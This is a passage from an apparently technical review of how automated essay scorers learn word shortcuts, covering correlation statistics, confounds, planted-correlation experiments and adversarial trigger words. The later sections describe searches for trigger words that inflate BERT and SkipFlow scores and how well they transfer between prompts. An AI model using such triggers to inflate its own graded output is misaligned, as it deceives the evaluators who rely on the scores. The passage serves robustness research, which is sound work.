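In a hypothetical set of 1,000 essays, 100 are in the top band, so p₀ is 0.1. A rare word appears in two essays, both in the top band. A common word appears in 300 essays, 60 of them in the top band.

For the rare word, p(band | word) = 2/2 = 1, so the PMI is ln(1/0.1) = ln 10 = 2.30. For the common word, p(band | word) = 60/300 = 0.2, so the PMI is ln(0.2/0.1) = ln 2 = 0.69. PMI therefore ranks the rare word above the common one.

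The z-statistic for the common word is (0.2 − 0.1) / √(0.09/300), or 5.8. The log-odds in the table are calculated from the number of essays with and without each word, with 0.5 added to every count.

| Measure | Rare word (2 of 2) | Common word (60 of 300) |
|---|---|---|
| PMI | 2.30 | 0.69 |
| Smoothed log-odds ratio | 3.82 | 1.41 |
| Log-odds ratio divided by its standard error | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| z-statistic of Gardner and colleagues | 4.2 | 5.8 |
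| Probability of a result this strong by chance | 0.01 | Less than 0.000001 |

If the rare word has no connection with quality, the chance that the first essay containing it is in the top band is 100/1,000. If the first is, the chance that the second is too is 99/999. Multiplying these gives the chance that both are in the top band, which is 0.0099, or about 0.01.

A probability of 0.01 would be fairly convincing if a researcher had chosen the word in advance, but researchers usually test every word in the collection. If 1,000 words each appear in exactly two essays and have nothing to do with quality, about ten of them will appear only in top-band essays, and PMI would put all ten at the top of the list.

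The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. With 5,000 words and a level of 0.01, a word passes only if its chance probability is below 0.000002. Only the common word passes. A word found only in top-band essays would have to appear in at least six of them to pass.

The rare word's z-statistic of 4.2 is misleading because it corresponds to a probability of about one in 90,000 on a normal curve, when the true probability is one in 100. Gardner and colleagues note that the normal approximation holds only when n is large. For rare words, researchers should calculate the exact probability or leave the word out, as Fang and colleagues did for words that occurred fewer than 20 times.

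A minimum count does not solve the ranking problem by itself. Monroe and colleagues cite a published list of the baby names that best signalled well-educated parents. The list excluded names with fewer than ten uses, but they suspected that the top names had barely more than ten. If so, the cut-off would have removed the rarest names and left the next rarest at the top.

Another option is stronger smoothing, such as adding 100 to each count before calculating PMI, as Gururangan and colleagues did. With three equally common labels, a word seen twice, both times in contradictions, then has counts of 102, 100 and 100. Its share of contradictions falls from 100% to 34%, barely above the one-third expected by chance. Adding 100 suits a collection as large as SNLI but would hide most patterns in 1,000 essays.

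Some researchers use a much weaker threshold. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026), a comparison of feedback that language models wrote for different kinds of student, kept words with at least 30 occurrences and a z-score above 1.96 or below −1.96. About 5% of unrelated words would pass this z-score cutoff by chance, or about 250 in a vocabulary of 5,000. Such a list can help explore the data, but any one word on it needs further evidence.

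In a very large collection, even tiny differences can be statistically significant. If a word appears in 10,000 essays and p₀ is 0.1, a top-band share of 11.4% passes the corrected test. In SNLI, the words with the highest z-statistics for the label "might be true" were "for" and "to". The z-statistic measures how sure a researcher can be that a correlation exists, while PMI and the log-odds ratio measure how strong it is, so a good list of suspect words includes both kinds of measure.

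Ravindran and Choi ranked words by log-odds ratio but don't mention smoothing, a minimum count or dividing by the standard error, so rare words may dominate their top 100. If so, the DeBERTa scorer's training data contained few examples linking those words to high scores, and its failure to reward them is weaker evidence that it discounts words used out of context.

### Essay length

Passing a statistical test rules out chance, but not other explanations. The most important is length, because a longer essay is more likely to contain any given word.

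Suppose a word occurs once in every 1,000 words, whoever is writing. It appears in about 18% of 200-word essays and 45% of 600-word essays. If the 100 top-band essays have 600 words each and the other 900 have 200, the word appears in about 45 top-band essays and 163 others. The top band's share is 45/208, or 22%, and the z-statistic is 5.6. This is almost as high as the z-statistic for the common word in the worked example, even though this word is related to quality only through essay length.

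Essay length is a strong rival explanation for a word–score correlation because it predicts scores well. Gao and colleagues note that predictions from an early version of e-rater differed little from predictions based on length alone. Age can also confound the correlation. In PERSUADE, essays by sixth-graders average about 295 words and essays by eleventh-graders about 611, and older students are also likely to know different words.

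The remedy is to compare essays of similar length, which statisticians call stratifying. The table divides the essays from the worked example into two groups.

| | Essays | In the top band | Containing the common word | Expected in the top band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 600 | 12 (2%) | 110 | 2.2 |
| Long | 400 | 88 (22%) | 190 | 41.8 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 300 | 44 |

The last column multiplies the number of essays with the word by the share of that length group in the top band. Without stratifying, the expected number was 30. Now it is 44, so much of the surplus among the 60 observed essays was due to length. If s stands for a group, nₛ for its number of essays with the word and pₛ for its share in the top band, the z-statistic becomes

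z = (observed − Σ nₛpₛ) / √(Σ nₛpₛ(1 − pₛ))

This gives (60 − 44)/5.9, or 2.7, down from 5.8, so the word no longer passes a correction for 5,000 tests. Some of the remaining surplus could come from length, since essays within the "long" group also differ in length.

Stratifying by length can remove real evidence too. A student with a third good argument needs an extra paragraph to explain it, and may use "habitat" only there. The adjusted figure shows only whether the word helps predict the score once length is known.

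### Different prompts

Pooling essays on different prompts can make words correlate with scores because of their topic. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 essays are about forests, and 90 of those are in the top band. The other 500 are about driverless cars, and 10 of those are in the top band. The word "trees" appears in 400 of the forest essays, including 72 in the top band, and in none of the driverless car essays. In the pooled data, 18% of essays with "trees" are in the top band, compared with 10% overall, and the z-statistic is 5.3. Among the forest essays alone, the share is 18% with or without the word, so the z-statistic is 0.

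ASAP's different score scales make this worse. If the raw scores were pooled, nearly every topic word from the prompt with a maximum of 60 would seem to indicate an excellent essay, compared with words from a prompt with a maximum of 3. *Empirical Analysis of the Effect of Context* (2025) describes rescaling the scores within each prompt, after which the correlation between prompt and score disappeared. Rescaling makes average scores comparable, but the share of essays in the top band can still vary between prompts. It is safer to compare essays only with others on the same prompt and then combine the results, using the same formula as for length.

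Some of the words that Ravindran and Choi found for low-scoring essays may reflect which prompt the essays answered, not just how well they were written. One is "luke", which may be a name from one prompt's source text. Another is "electrol", presumably a misspelling of "electoral". It is a real error, but it may rank high partly because essays on a prompt about elections scored low. Ravindran and Choi describe no adjustment for differences between prompts.

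Another method is to calculate a z-score for each word on each prompt and rank the words by their lowest z-score. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) applies this rule to texts from two benchmarks. A word with z-scores of 9 and 0.5 would rank below one with 3 and 3. The method favours words that go with high scores on every prompt, so it suits a search for general academic vocabulary but not for topic words that a student could memorise for one prompt.

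Stratifying by both prompt and length leaves very few essays in each group. PERSUADE has about sixty essays with the top score per prompt, so dividing them into five length groups leaves an average of twelve in each. Combining scores of 5 and 6 into one band makes the groups larger but treats the two scores as equivalent.

### Repeated words

A researcher can count the essays that contain a word or count every occurrence of it. Gardner and colleagues counted occurrences. The choice makes little difference in SNLI, where sentences are usually under a dozen words long, but it matters more in essays, where writers often repeat words.

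Suppose one top-band student uses "stewardship" 12 times and nobody else uses it. If the top band holds 10% of the essays and all essays are the same length, a test that treats the 12 occurrences as independent gives a probability of 0.1¹², or one in a trillion, that they would all fall in the top band. Counting essays instead of occurrences gives a probability of 0.1, because all the evidence comes from one student.

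*Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) therefore bases its log-odds ratios on the number of documents that contain a word. It describes this method as immune to repetition within a document and less sensitive to length than counting occurrences. Length still affects the counts, as the example of the neutral word in 200-word and 600-word essays shows. Dividing occurrences by total words would remove that effect but bring back the repetition problem. For essays, the best approach is to count how many essays contain the word and to compare essays of similar length.

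Even then, essays may not be independent. Thirty students with the same teacher may all have learned "stewardship" in the same lesson. If the data include each essay's class or school, a researcher can count the classes or schools that show the pattern instead of the essays.

### Checking on held-out essays

The researcher can also pick suspect words using one part of the collection and recalculate their correlations on the rest. Correlations that arose by chance mostly disappear, as they do when researchers test a scorer on held-out essays. If the ten rare words that appeared only in top-band essays had no connection with quality, about one in ten of their occurrences in the remaining essays would be in the top band.

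Checking correlations on held-out essays also corrects for inflated estimates. Words reach the top of a list partly because they are informative and partly by chance in that sample, so their correlations tend to shrink on new essays. The held-out estimate is therefore the better guide to how much a word could help a scorer.

A random split doesn't remove the other explanations, because long essays will have more room for each word in both halves, and students from one class will probably appear in both. Assigning whole classes or schools to one half is a stricter test, because a word that one teacher taught will then lose its correlation in the other half.

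### What the statistics can't show about a scorer

All these calculations use only the essays and their human scores, so they can show that a shortcut is available but not that a scorer uses it. For example, "presendent" predicts a low score, but a scorer that already responds to misspellings in general gains little from treating this one separately.

A scorer may also respond strongly to a word that was rare or absent in its training essays, because the word's internal representation happens to resemble those of words that were common in good essays. A search limited to word–score correlations would miss such a word.

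For these reasons, Gardner and colleagues ran a separate test on trained models to show that they used the words, rather than relying on the z-statistics. The equivalent test for an essay scorer is to change the word in an essay, leave everything else the same, and compare the predicted scores before and after.

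## Whether the correlation in the data causes the model's response

Changing a word in an essay and rescoring the essay can show that a scorer responds to the word, but not what caused the response. Saying that the scorer learned a shortcut from a word–score correlation means claiming that the word goes with certain scores in the training essays, that the scorer's prediction changes when the word does, and that the correlation caused this response. The last claim implies that the scorer would respond less, or not at all, if it had been trained on the same essays without the correlation.

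A word can correlate with low scores in the training data, and the model can lower scores for it, without the correlation causing the model's response. Suppose "presendent" is more common in low-scored essays, and a scorer takes off points for it. If the developers changed every "presendent" in the training essays to "president" and retrained the scorer, it might still take off points for the misspelling, because the essays would still contain hundreds of other misspellings that go with low scores.

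### Correlations that a model does not use

A correlation can also be strong and have no effect on a model. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained two classifiers, based on BERT and RoBERTa, to decide whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They picked ten surface features that each correlated with one of these labels, then had a language model rewrite the sentences to remove a feature without changing the correct label. If a classifier became less confident in the correlated label, it had been relying on the feature.

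BERT relied on nine of the ten features and RoBERTa on only six, although both had learned from the same data. Sentence pairs with "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second had ten times the odds of being contradictions, but neither model relied on this pattern.

Ravuru and Srivastava also tested 13 features of wording in film reviews that correlated strongly with praise or criticism. Removing them had almost no effect on BERT's predictions. Each rewrite had to keep the reviewer's opinion, so it usually replaced one word of praise with another. BERT was probably responding to the opinion and did not need any particular word. The equivalent test for an essay would replace "habitat" with "the places where animals live". If the score stayed the same, the scorer would be responding to the idea.

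Ravuru and Srivastava checked 100 rewrites and found that six did not keep the correct label. A rewrite can also change other things about a sentence, and many of theirs removed several features at once, so each measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of a single feature.

### What attribution, insertion and deletion can show

Attributions can suggest which words to test. Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024) object in *Beyond Agreement* that the method Singla and colleagues used works at the level of single words and can't show whether a scorer uses broader qualities such as cohesion.

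Comparing correlations, as Gao and colleagues do for speaking time, has a different weakness. If the model's scores correlate more strongly with "habitat" than human scores do, the model may be overvaluing the word itself or something that usually comes with it, such as a discussion of wildlife.

Inserting a word into an essay directly tests how the model responds to it, but also makes the essay longer and often less coherent. A fair comparison is to insert a different word of similar length and frequency in the same place, so that only the choice of word differs. Deleting a word shortens the essay and can break a sentence. For example, removing "habitat" from "the loss of habitat harms birds" leaves "the loss of harms birds", and the model may be reacting to the broken grammar. Substituting another word that fits the sentence avoids most of these problems.

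All these methods examine a scorer after training. They can establish that it responds to a word, but they can't show what caused the response, because they don't vary the training essays.

### Controlled rewrites of whole essays

Wang and colleagues tested qualities broader than single words. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa on essays by English learners, then changed one quality of each test essay at a time. They used GPT-4 Turbo to correct errors and to make the language simpler or more complex, and ordinary programs to add errors, swap words or shuffle sentences.

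They checked the GPT-4 rewrites with seven measurements, including essay length, sentence length and error density. Correcting errors left the vocabulary almost unchanged, and making the language more complex had little effect on length. Essays with a richer vocabulary are often longer, so without this check a scorer that seemed to respond to vocabulary could be responding to length.

The table shows the average change in score, on a scale of 1 to 5, for 1,100 TOEFL essays. GPT-4 scored the essays without any scored examples.

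| Change to the essay | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | +1.03 | +0.99 | +0.99 | +0.92 |
| Spelling errors added | −0.92 | −0.79 | −0.92 | −0.80 |
| Nearby words swapped | −1.26 | −1.13 | −1.24 | −0.80 |
| Language made more complex | +0.42 | +0.24 | +0.33 | +0.66 |
| Language made simpler | −0.69 | −0.35 | −0.27 | −0.24 |
| Sentences shuffled across the essay | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.29 |

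The fine-tuned scorers responded to errors and complexity in the direction a rubric would suggest, but barely responded when the sentences were out of order. GPT-4 responded more to sentence order, though its scores agreed much less with those of human raters overall.

Results were less consistent on a second collection, ELLIPSE, where more complex language raised BERT's scores by 0.31 points and RoBERTa's by 0.25 but lowered DeBERTa's by 0.08. Complex language had raised DeBERTa's scores when it was trained on the first collection. This reversal is weak evidence that the training data shaped the response, because the two collections also differ in their writers, raters and scoring scales.

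No one rescored the rewritten essays by hand, so the experiment shows whether scores moved in the expected direction but not whether they moved by the right amount. Each GPT-4 rewrite also changed many words and some sentence structures at once. In one example, a student's "store" became a "boutique" and then an "emporium". A higher score for that version doesn't show how the scorer would respond to "emporium" alone.

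### Word order

Changing the order of words directly tests the claim that a scorer only adds up word values, because the essay keeps exactly the same words and such a scorer would give it the same score. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the program swapped 30% of the words in half of the sentences, or roughly 15% of all the words. The fine-tuned scorers took off more than a point, over a quarter of the score range.

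The older scorers that Singla and colleagues tested gave a very different result. Shuffling the sentences changed scores by 10% for SkipFlow, 3% for the BERT-based scorer and 2% for the memory network. About half of the scores that changed went up. Singla and colleagues say that shuffling individual words had similar results, but they don't give separate figures. In one example, they kept only the 40% of words with the highest attributions and shuffled them. SkipFlow gave the shuffled words 26 out of 30 and the original essay 25.

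Some short-answer scorers had the same weakness. Ding and colleagues found that one scorer accepted up to 60% of answers made by shuffling the words of real answers.

The DeBERTa scorer that Ravindran and Choi tested reacted far more strongly. Shuffling an essay's words lowered its score by an average of 2.10 points on a scale of 1 to 6. Essays that human raters had scored 6 lost 4.29 points, while those scored 1 lost 0.39. If the scorer's original predictions matched the human scores on average, shuffling lowered the best essays to about 1.7 and the weakest to about 0.6, shrinking the gap between them from 5 points to 1.1. If the scorer had given each word a fixed value, the gap would have stayed at 5 points.

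The change in score when words are shuffled rules out a pure bag-of-words scorer, but not every shortcut based on words. A scorer could give shuffled text a very low score because it is ungrammatical, and still give too much credit for "stewardship" in a fluent sentence. Swapping whole passages had little effect on the score.

### The 2021 and 2025 experiments compared

The two main sets of word-insertion experiments seem to contradict each other, but they differed in almost every respect:

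| | Singla and colleagues (2021) | Ravindran and Choi (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Scorers | SkipFlow, a memory network and a BERT-based scorer | Fine-tuned DeBERTa |
| Essays available | 723 to 1,805 per prompt | 15,528 for training, across 15 prompts |
| Essays tested | 100 per prompt | 10,356 |
| Choice of words | Search for words that moved the scorer | Random draws from the 100 words most typical of high-scored essays |
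| Number of words added | 3 to 20 | 10 |
| Result | Three-word triggers raised 41% to 100% of scores, depending on the scorer and prompt | The average score fell by 0.09 points |
| Sentences or passages shuffled | Scores changed by 2% to 10% | The average score fell by 0.06 points |
| Words shuffled | "Similar" to shuffling sentences | The average score fell by 2.10 points |

The two results are compatible, because a random draw of words is an easier test for a scorer to pass than a search for the most effective words. The newer scorer's resistance could therefore come from DeBERTa's design, from fine-tuning the whole network, from having about ten times as many training essays, or from the easier test. More data could matter because a word that goes with high scores by chance in 1,000 essays is less likely to do so in 15,000. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train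 both kinds of scorer on the same number of essays and then run the same trigger search on each.

### Where trigger words might come from

Singla and colleagues explained trigger words by their correlation with scores. A rival explanation is that the search finds weaknesses in the scorer that training never corrected. The training essays contain only some of the possible combinations of the numbers that represent words, and the scorer may respond to other combinations more or less by accident.

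A very simple scorer shows how this could happen. Suppose it represents each word by two numbers, a and b, and adds

wₐa + w_b b

to the essay's score for every word. Training adjusts the weights wₐ and w_b to reduce the error. But if b is 0 for every word in the training essays, changing w_b has no effect on the error, so training gives no reason to change it. The weight stays at its random starting value, say 0.4. If "yawing" has the numbers (0, 3), adding it to an essay raises the score by 0.4 × 3, or 1.2 points, although no training essay ever linked it to a high score.

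Real scorers represent each word with hundreds of numbers, and training usually affects all of them to some extent. Many developers also apply a penalty that pulls unneeded weights towards zero. But a search through thousands of words picks out the largest effects, so even a few combinations of numbers that training constrains poorly could produce triggers.

The models may respond to rare triggers such as "yawing" and "tallet" without having seen them in the training essays. Singla and colleagues note that these words were in the model's vocabulary, but a vocabulary can include words that the training essays don't. SkipFlow takes its word representations from GloVe, a set of word vectors learned from other text, and BERT can build almost any word from smaller pieces.

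Singla and colleagues don't report how often "yawing" or "tallet" occurs in ASAP, so it's unclear whether either word correlated with scores. This could be checked by searching each scorer's training essays. If a word never occurs there, its own correlation can't explain the scorer's response. If it occurs once or twice, any correlation is probably due to chance, though the scorer could still have learned it.

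Even a word absent from the training essays could affect the score because of correlations, if it resembles words common in high-scored essays. Retraining the scorer several times from different random starting weights would help show whether a word's effect comes from a correlation or from random weights left over after training. An effect due to a correlation in the essays should usually persist, while one due to leftover random weights should often disappear or reverse.

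### Planted correlations

The most direct way to test causation is to create a correlation, train a model on the altered data and see whether it responds. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) did this with online reviews rated from one to five stars. They removed "honestly" from the reviews, then added it back more often to reviews with higher ratings. When the correlation was strongest, they added it to none of the one-star reviews, 25% of the two-star reviews, and so on up to all of the five-star reviews.

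Zhou and colleagues then tested BERT on new reviews with the same pattern and on reviews with the pattern reversed, so that "honestly" appeared in every one-star review and no five-star review. Reversing the pattern lowered BERT's accuracy from 63.4% to 36.4%. In a similar experiment on emotions, accuracy fell from 91.4% to 20.3%. When they weakened the planted correlation, accuracy usually fell less.

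Attributions followed the same pattern. With the correlation at full strength, "honestly" had an average attribution of 1.58 towards a five-star rating, compared with almost zero for other words. At 80% strength, the average for "honestly" was 0.53. Attribution can therefore detect a shortcut, but a high value in an ordinary model does not show what caused it.

Newer and larger models were not reliably immune. On the reviews, Zhou and colleagues measured performance with macro F1, which combines two kinds of error and gives each rating equal weight:

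| Model | Same pattern | Reversed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.46 |

The 13-billion-parameter model had the largest drop, but it was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that larger models are worse.

A model can extend a correlation to new words that resemble the ones it was trained on, which is relevant to triggers such as "yawing". Zhou and colleagues began each review with a sentence saying where it was written, naming a country more often in good reviews and a city more often in bad ones. The test reviews used countries and cities that had not appeared in these sentences during training, but reversing the pattern still lowered BERT's accuracy from 65.0% to 38.1%.

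These experiments show that a word–label correlation can cause a response, but the correlation was much stronger than any likely to occur in essays. With the correlation at full strength and each star rating equally common, half of all reviews contain "honestly". Reviews with the word have an average rating of 4, compared with 2 for the rest, and the word alone accounts for half of the variation in ratings. Few essay words are both that common and that informative, and an essay scorer has many other cues.

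Filtering can create a correlation without adding any words. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a set of restaurant reviews filtered to keep only positive reviews that mentioned ambiance and negative reviews that didn't. The model learned to predict a positive opinion whenever a review mentioned ambiance. Researchers could filter essays the same way, although this would also change which essays the scorer learns from.

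No one seems to have published an experiment that adds or removes a word–score correlation in essays and then retrains the scorer. Ding and colleagues came closest. They retrained their short-answer scorer without some of its features, but this changed what the scorer could detect and left the correlations in the data.

### Responses that do not come from scored essays

A scorer may also respond to a word because of what the underlying network learned before it was fine-tuned on scored essays. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4, given no scored examples, took off 0.80 points for added spelling errors and gave 0.66 more for complex language. Its general training text may have included some graded essays, but it had not learned from the scores in this collection. If a fine-tuned scorer starts from a network with similar tendencies, some of its response to vocabulary may predate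 the fine-tuning.

Huang and colleagues found related evidence in their 25 language models, which also had no training on scored essays. Pushing a model's internal numbers along the direction for a rubric trait raised the score by an average of 0.17 to 0.36 points for five of the six traits. Choosing the trait that matched the essay's weakness added only 0.0074 points.

They also found that a model can contain information without using it to produce a score. On the longest writing task, a simple regression on the models' internal numbers accounted for an average of 77% of the variation in human scores. But the direction that predicted human scores influenced the models' own scores less than the trait directions did. The direction for the relevance of an argument was clearly distinct from the one for grammar, but pushing along the relevance direction had no detectable effect. Finding a representation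 of "vocabulary" inside a scorer would therefore not show that vocabulary determines its scores.

The overlap between traits may come from the models, or it may reflect the halo effect in human scoring, in which a rater's overall impression influences the marks for separate qualities. Huang and colleagues had only overall human scores for these essays, so they couldn't tell which. Their models were also weak scorers, with a median correlation of 0.41 with human scores. A fine-tuned scorer might separate the traits better.

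For single words, these results mean that a test of causation needs a baseline. If a fine-tuned scorer gives essays higher scores with "children" than with "kids", the scored essays are not necessarily the cause, because the network may have associated "children" with better writing before fine-tuning.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

The experiment would train several scorers on the same essays and scores, changing only which words go with which scores. Near-synonyms such as "perhaps" and "maybe" would work well because swapping them hardly affects an essay's length, content or quality.

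Researchers could make three versions of the PERSUADE training set. In version A, 80% of the high-scored essays that contain either word would use "perhaps", and 80% of the low-scored ones would use "maybe". Version B would reverse this, and version C would assign the words at random. The researchers would train several scorers on each version from different random starting weights. They would then score new essays twice, once with "perhaps" and once with "maybe", and calculate

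Δ = average score with "perhaps" − average score with "maybe"

If Δ is 0.15 points for version A and −0.05 for version B, half the difference between them, 0.10, is the effect of the correlation. Their average, 0.05, is a preference for "perhaps" from another source, such as the network's earlier training. As a check, version C should also give a value near 0.05.

If A and B gave the same result, the planted correlation had no effect. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with other word pairs and with weaker and stronger correlations, since a scorer might learn a strong correlation but not a weak one. They could also add the words to the end of an essay. A scorer that gives higher scores for "perhaps" within a sentence but not at the end of the essay has learned the correlation but also uses context.

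Running the trigger search on every version would test Singla and colleagues' explanation. If "perhaps" became a trigger for higher scores only in version A, the correlation would be the cause. If words like "yawing" were triggers in every version, and changed with the random starting weights, the rival explanation would be more likely. Training both SkipFlow and DeBERTa on 1,000 essays and on 15,000 would also show whether DeBERTa's resistance comes from its design or from the amount of data.

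## What happens on prompts the scorer was not trained on

A word's correlation with scores depends partly on the question the students answered. *Task-Independent Features for Automated Essay Grading* (Zesch, Wojatzki and Scholten-Akoun, 2015) explains that one of the eight ASAP prompts asks students to describe the mood of a memoir, and another asks what obstacles the builders of the Empire State Building faced. A scorer trained only on the memoir essays might learn to add half a point each for "gratitude" and "excerpt", because both words were more common in the better essays.

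Almost nobody writes "gratitude" on the building prompt, so the scorer loses a cue that used to help it. When a student does write it, the word is probably off topic, but the essay still gains half a point. "Excerpt" could be unrelated to essay quality on this prompt, because strong and weak students alike will copy the word if the question uses it. If half of the essays at every score level contain it, the average prediction rises by a quarter of a point, and two equally good essays can end up half a point apart.

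Misspellings and general academic words, such as "consequently", should keep more of their correlation with scores when the prompt changes than words tied to the original topic do. A scorer that relies on individual words could therefore do badly or fairly well on a new prompt, depending on which words it relies on.

### Kinds of change

New essays can differ from the training essays in several ways, and each weakens different correlations:

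| What is new | What can stay the same | Correlations likely to weaken |
|---|---|---|
| The essays only | Prompt, type of writer, rubric | Those due to chance |
| The prompt | Type of writer, rubric | Those due to chance or topic |
| The writers | Prompt, rubric | Those that depend on one group's habits or level |
| The rubric | Everything else, even the essays | Those with qualities that no longer count |

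For example, "therefore" might separate strong from weak 12-year-olds but not university applicants, nearly all of whom use it.

*When Rubrics Change* (Kumar, Wittawatolarn and colleagues, 2026) describes a rubric as a function that gives each essay a score. A new prompt changes the essays but, in principle, not the function, whereas a new rubric changes the function, so the same essay can get a different score. For example, the word "however" may correlate with high scores under a rubric that rewards answering counterarguments but be uncorrelated with scores under one that rewards using facts.

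When a scorer is used on a new prompt, several things often change at once. Moving from one ASAP prompt to another can also change the genre and the score scale, so a fall in accuracy doesn't by itself show that the scorer relied on the first prompt's words.

### The leave-one-prompt-out test

The usual test of cross-prompt scoring holds out one prompt at a time. With ASAP, researchers train a scorer on seven prompts and compute its QWK on the eighth. They repeat this for each prompt and average the eight results.

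The different score scales make this harder. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Domain Generalization for Prompt-Aware Essay Scoring via Disentangled Representation Learning*, converted every training score to a position between 0 and 1 on its scale. The standard formula is

y′ = (y − lowest possible score) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

Prompts have different score ranges, so the researchers rescale all scores to run from 0 to 1. A 7 on the prompt with scores from 2 to 12 becomes 0.5, as does a 30 on the prompt with scores from 0 to 60. The scorer predicts a number between 0 and 1 for each essay on the new prompt, and the researchers convert it back to that prompt's scale. This assumes that essays halfway up two different scales are equally good, although the raters on one prompt may have been stricter.

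An error in this assumption can lower QWK a lot. Suppose four essays have human scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a scorer gives them 3, 4, 5 and 6. The ranking is perfect, but every score is one point too high. The average squared disagreement is 1, compared with 3.5 when every human score is paired with every predicted one, so the QWK is 1 − 1/3.5, or 0.71. A scorer's QWK could fall to this level on a new prompt even if the value it assigned to each word were correct.

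### Differential word use on new essays

Correlations don't have this problem, because adding the same amount to every prediction leaves them unchanged. *A Differential N-gram Use Measure for Automated Essay Scoring* uses correlations to test word values directly. The researchers used 5,852 persuasive essays on 15 prompts to calculate each word's differential use, which compares its frequency in high- and low-scored essays. Most of the writers were native English speakers at school or in their first year of college. The researchers then scored 480 TOEFL essays by non-native speakers on two prompts with these word values. They repeated the procedure for essays based on source texts, with 2,429 training essays on seven prompts and another 480 TOEFL essays.

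They also tried sequences of two or three words and sequences of parts of speech, such as "adjective, noun, verb". The table shows how each measure correlates with human scores.

| Measure | Persuasive, training | Persuasive, test | Source-based, training | Source-based, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 0.85 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Single words, without prompt-specific ones | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.01 |
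| Two-word sequences | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.16 |
| Three-word sequences | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| Three parts of speech | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.02 |

For persuasive essays, the single-word measure accounted for 72% of the variation in scores in the training set (0.85 squared) but only 6% in the test set. This is the most direct evidence that word values learned from one set of essays may be of little use for scoring another.

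This result is much weaker evidence that the change of topic was responsible. If prompt-specific words were the problem, removing them should have improved the test results, but the results got worse. The filter may also have removed useful general words. It removed any word outside the 2,500 most common in English that was significantly more frequent on one prompt than on the others, and some words would have met that threshold by chance.

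Part-of-speech sequences contain no topic words, yet their correlation with persuasive essay scores fell from 0.78 to 0.05. Something other than vocabulary must have caused most of that fall, and it probably affected the word measures too.

Chance may explain some of the drop in correlation. The training correlations were measured on the same essays used to calculate the word values, so a rare word's value partly reflected the score of the essay it was helping to predict. Longer sequences are rarer, which would explain why three-word sequences had the highest correlation in training and, for persuasive essays, the lowest of the word measures in the test. The test essays also had different writers, raters and rubrics, which could have contributed to the drop. To separate these causes, the researchers would have needed results for new essays by similar writers on the original prompts.

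### Removing the word features

Zesch and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of words. They converted the scores to a common scale, then trained a conventional scorer on one ASAP prompt and tested it on another, for all 56 ordered pairs of prompts. They repeated the experiment without the features they considered most dependent on the prompt: the most common words and word sequences, sequences of parts of speech, and essay length.

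For each pair, they reported how far QWK fell below that of a scorer trained on the test prompt itself. The average drop was 0.42 with all features and 0.36 without the prompt-dependent ones, which suggests that those features caused only a small part of the drop. The results look different when grouped by whether the prompts ask about a source text.

| Training and test prompts | Average fall, all features | Average fall, reduced features |
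|---|---|---|
| Both about a source text | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Both opinion or story | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| One of each type | 0.45 | 0.46 |

When a scorer moved from one prompt about a source text to another, removing the features cut the fall in accuracy by more than half. Topic words should matter most on these prompts, because a good answer has to discuss a particular text. Essay length is an unlikely explanation, since essays on all four prompts average about 150 words. The sequences of parts of speech could have contributed, and a scorer with fewer features may also have less accuracy to lose. Even so, the result is fairly good evidence that word features learned from essays about one source text lower accuracy on essays about another.

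Removing the same features made no difference when the scorer was trained on one type of prompt and tested on the other. The word features therefore didn't cause that fall in performance, though the change of genre or score scale may have.

The PERSUADE essays avoid those two complications because they share a genre and a scale. *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring* (Yang, Raković and colleagues, 2024) compared nine scorers on 20,626 of these essays from 12 prompts. The best scorer trained on the test prompt was a shortened version of BERT, with an average QWK of 0.811. The best scorer trained only on other prompts reached 0.744.

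Yang and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy of cross-prompt scorers to the loss of prompt-specific features such as word sequences. But their 0.744 came from the reduced scorer that Zesch and colleagues designed, and the full version, trained on the test prompt with word sequences included, reached only 0.733. For this design, moving to a new prompt without the word features did not lower overall accuracy. However, the reduced scorer was trained on about 19,000 essays on other prompts, compared with roughly 1,400 on the test prompt for the full version, so the extra data may have hidden a real loss. Yang and colleagues didn't test a BERT scorer on new prompts, so BERT's advantage could come from its design as much as from its access to the prompt's vocabulary.

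### Triggers that transfer between prompts

Singla and colleagues found trigger words by attacking a scorer trained on one ASAP prompt, then tried them on a scorer of the same design trained on a different prompt. In one passage, they write that about 80% of the attacks transferred. In another, they report that three-word triggers from a different prompt raised the scores of 95% of essays, by an average of about half the scale. This suggests that scorers do not learn trigger words only from correlations on their own prompts, because triggers learned that way should usually fail on another prompt.

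The two figures may measure different things, because the first seems to count attacks and the second counts essays. Singla and colleagues don't define a successful transfer or list the pairs of prompts behind either number. The 95% is also surprisingly high, because their three-word triggers raised only 68% of scores on average when used on the prompt they were designed for. A trigger from another prompt should not normally do better than one designed for the prompt under attack, so the 95% probably comes from a favourable pair.

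Singla and colleagues plot only one pair of prompts, with SkipFlow as the scorer. They tested triggers from prompt 5, the memoir, on prompt 4, which asks why a story ends as it does. Prompt 4 was also the one where scores were easiest to raise, of the five they report. The plotted triggers had 20 words, and the paper again gives no comparison with 20 random words.

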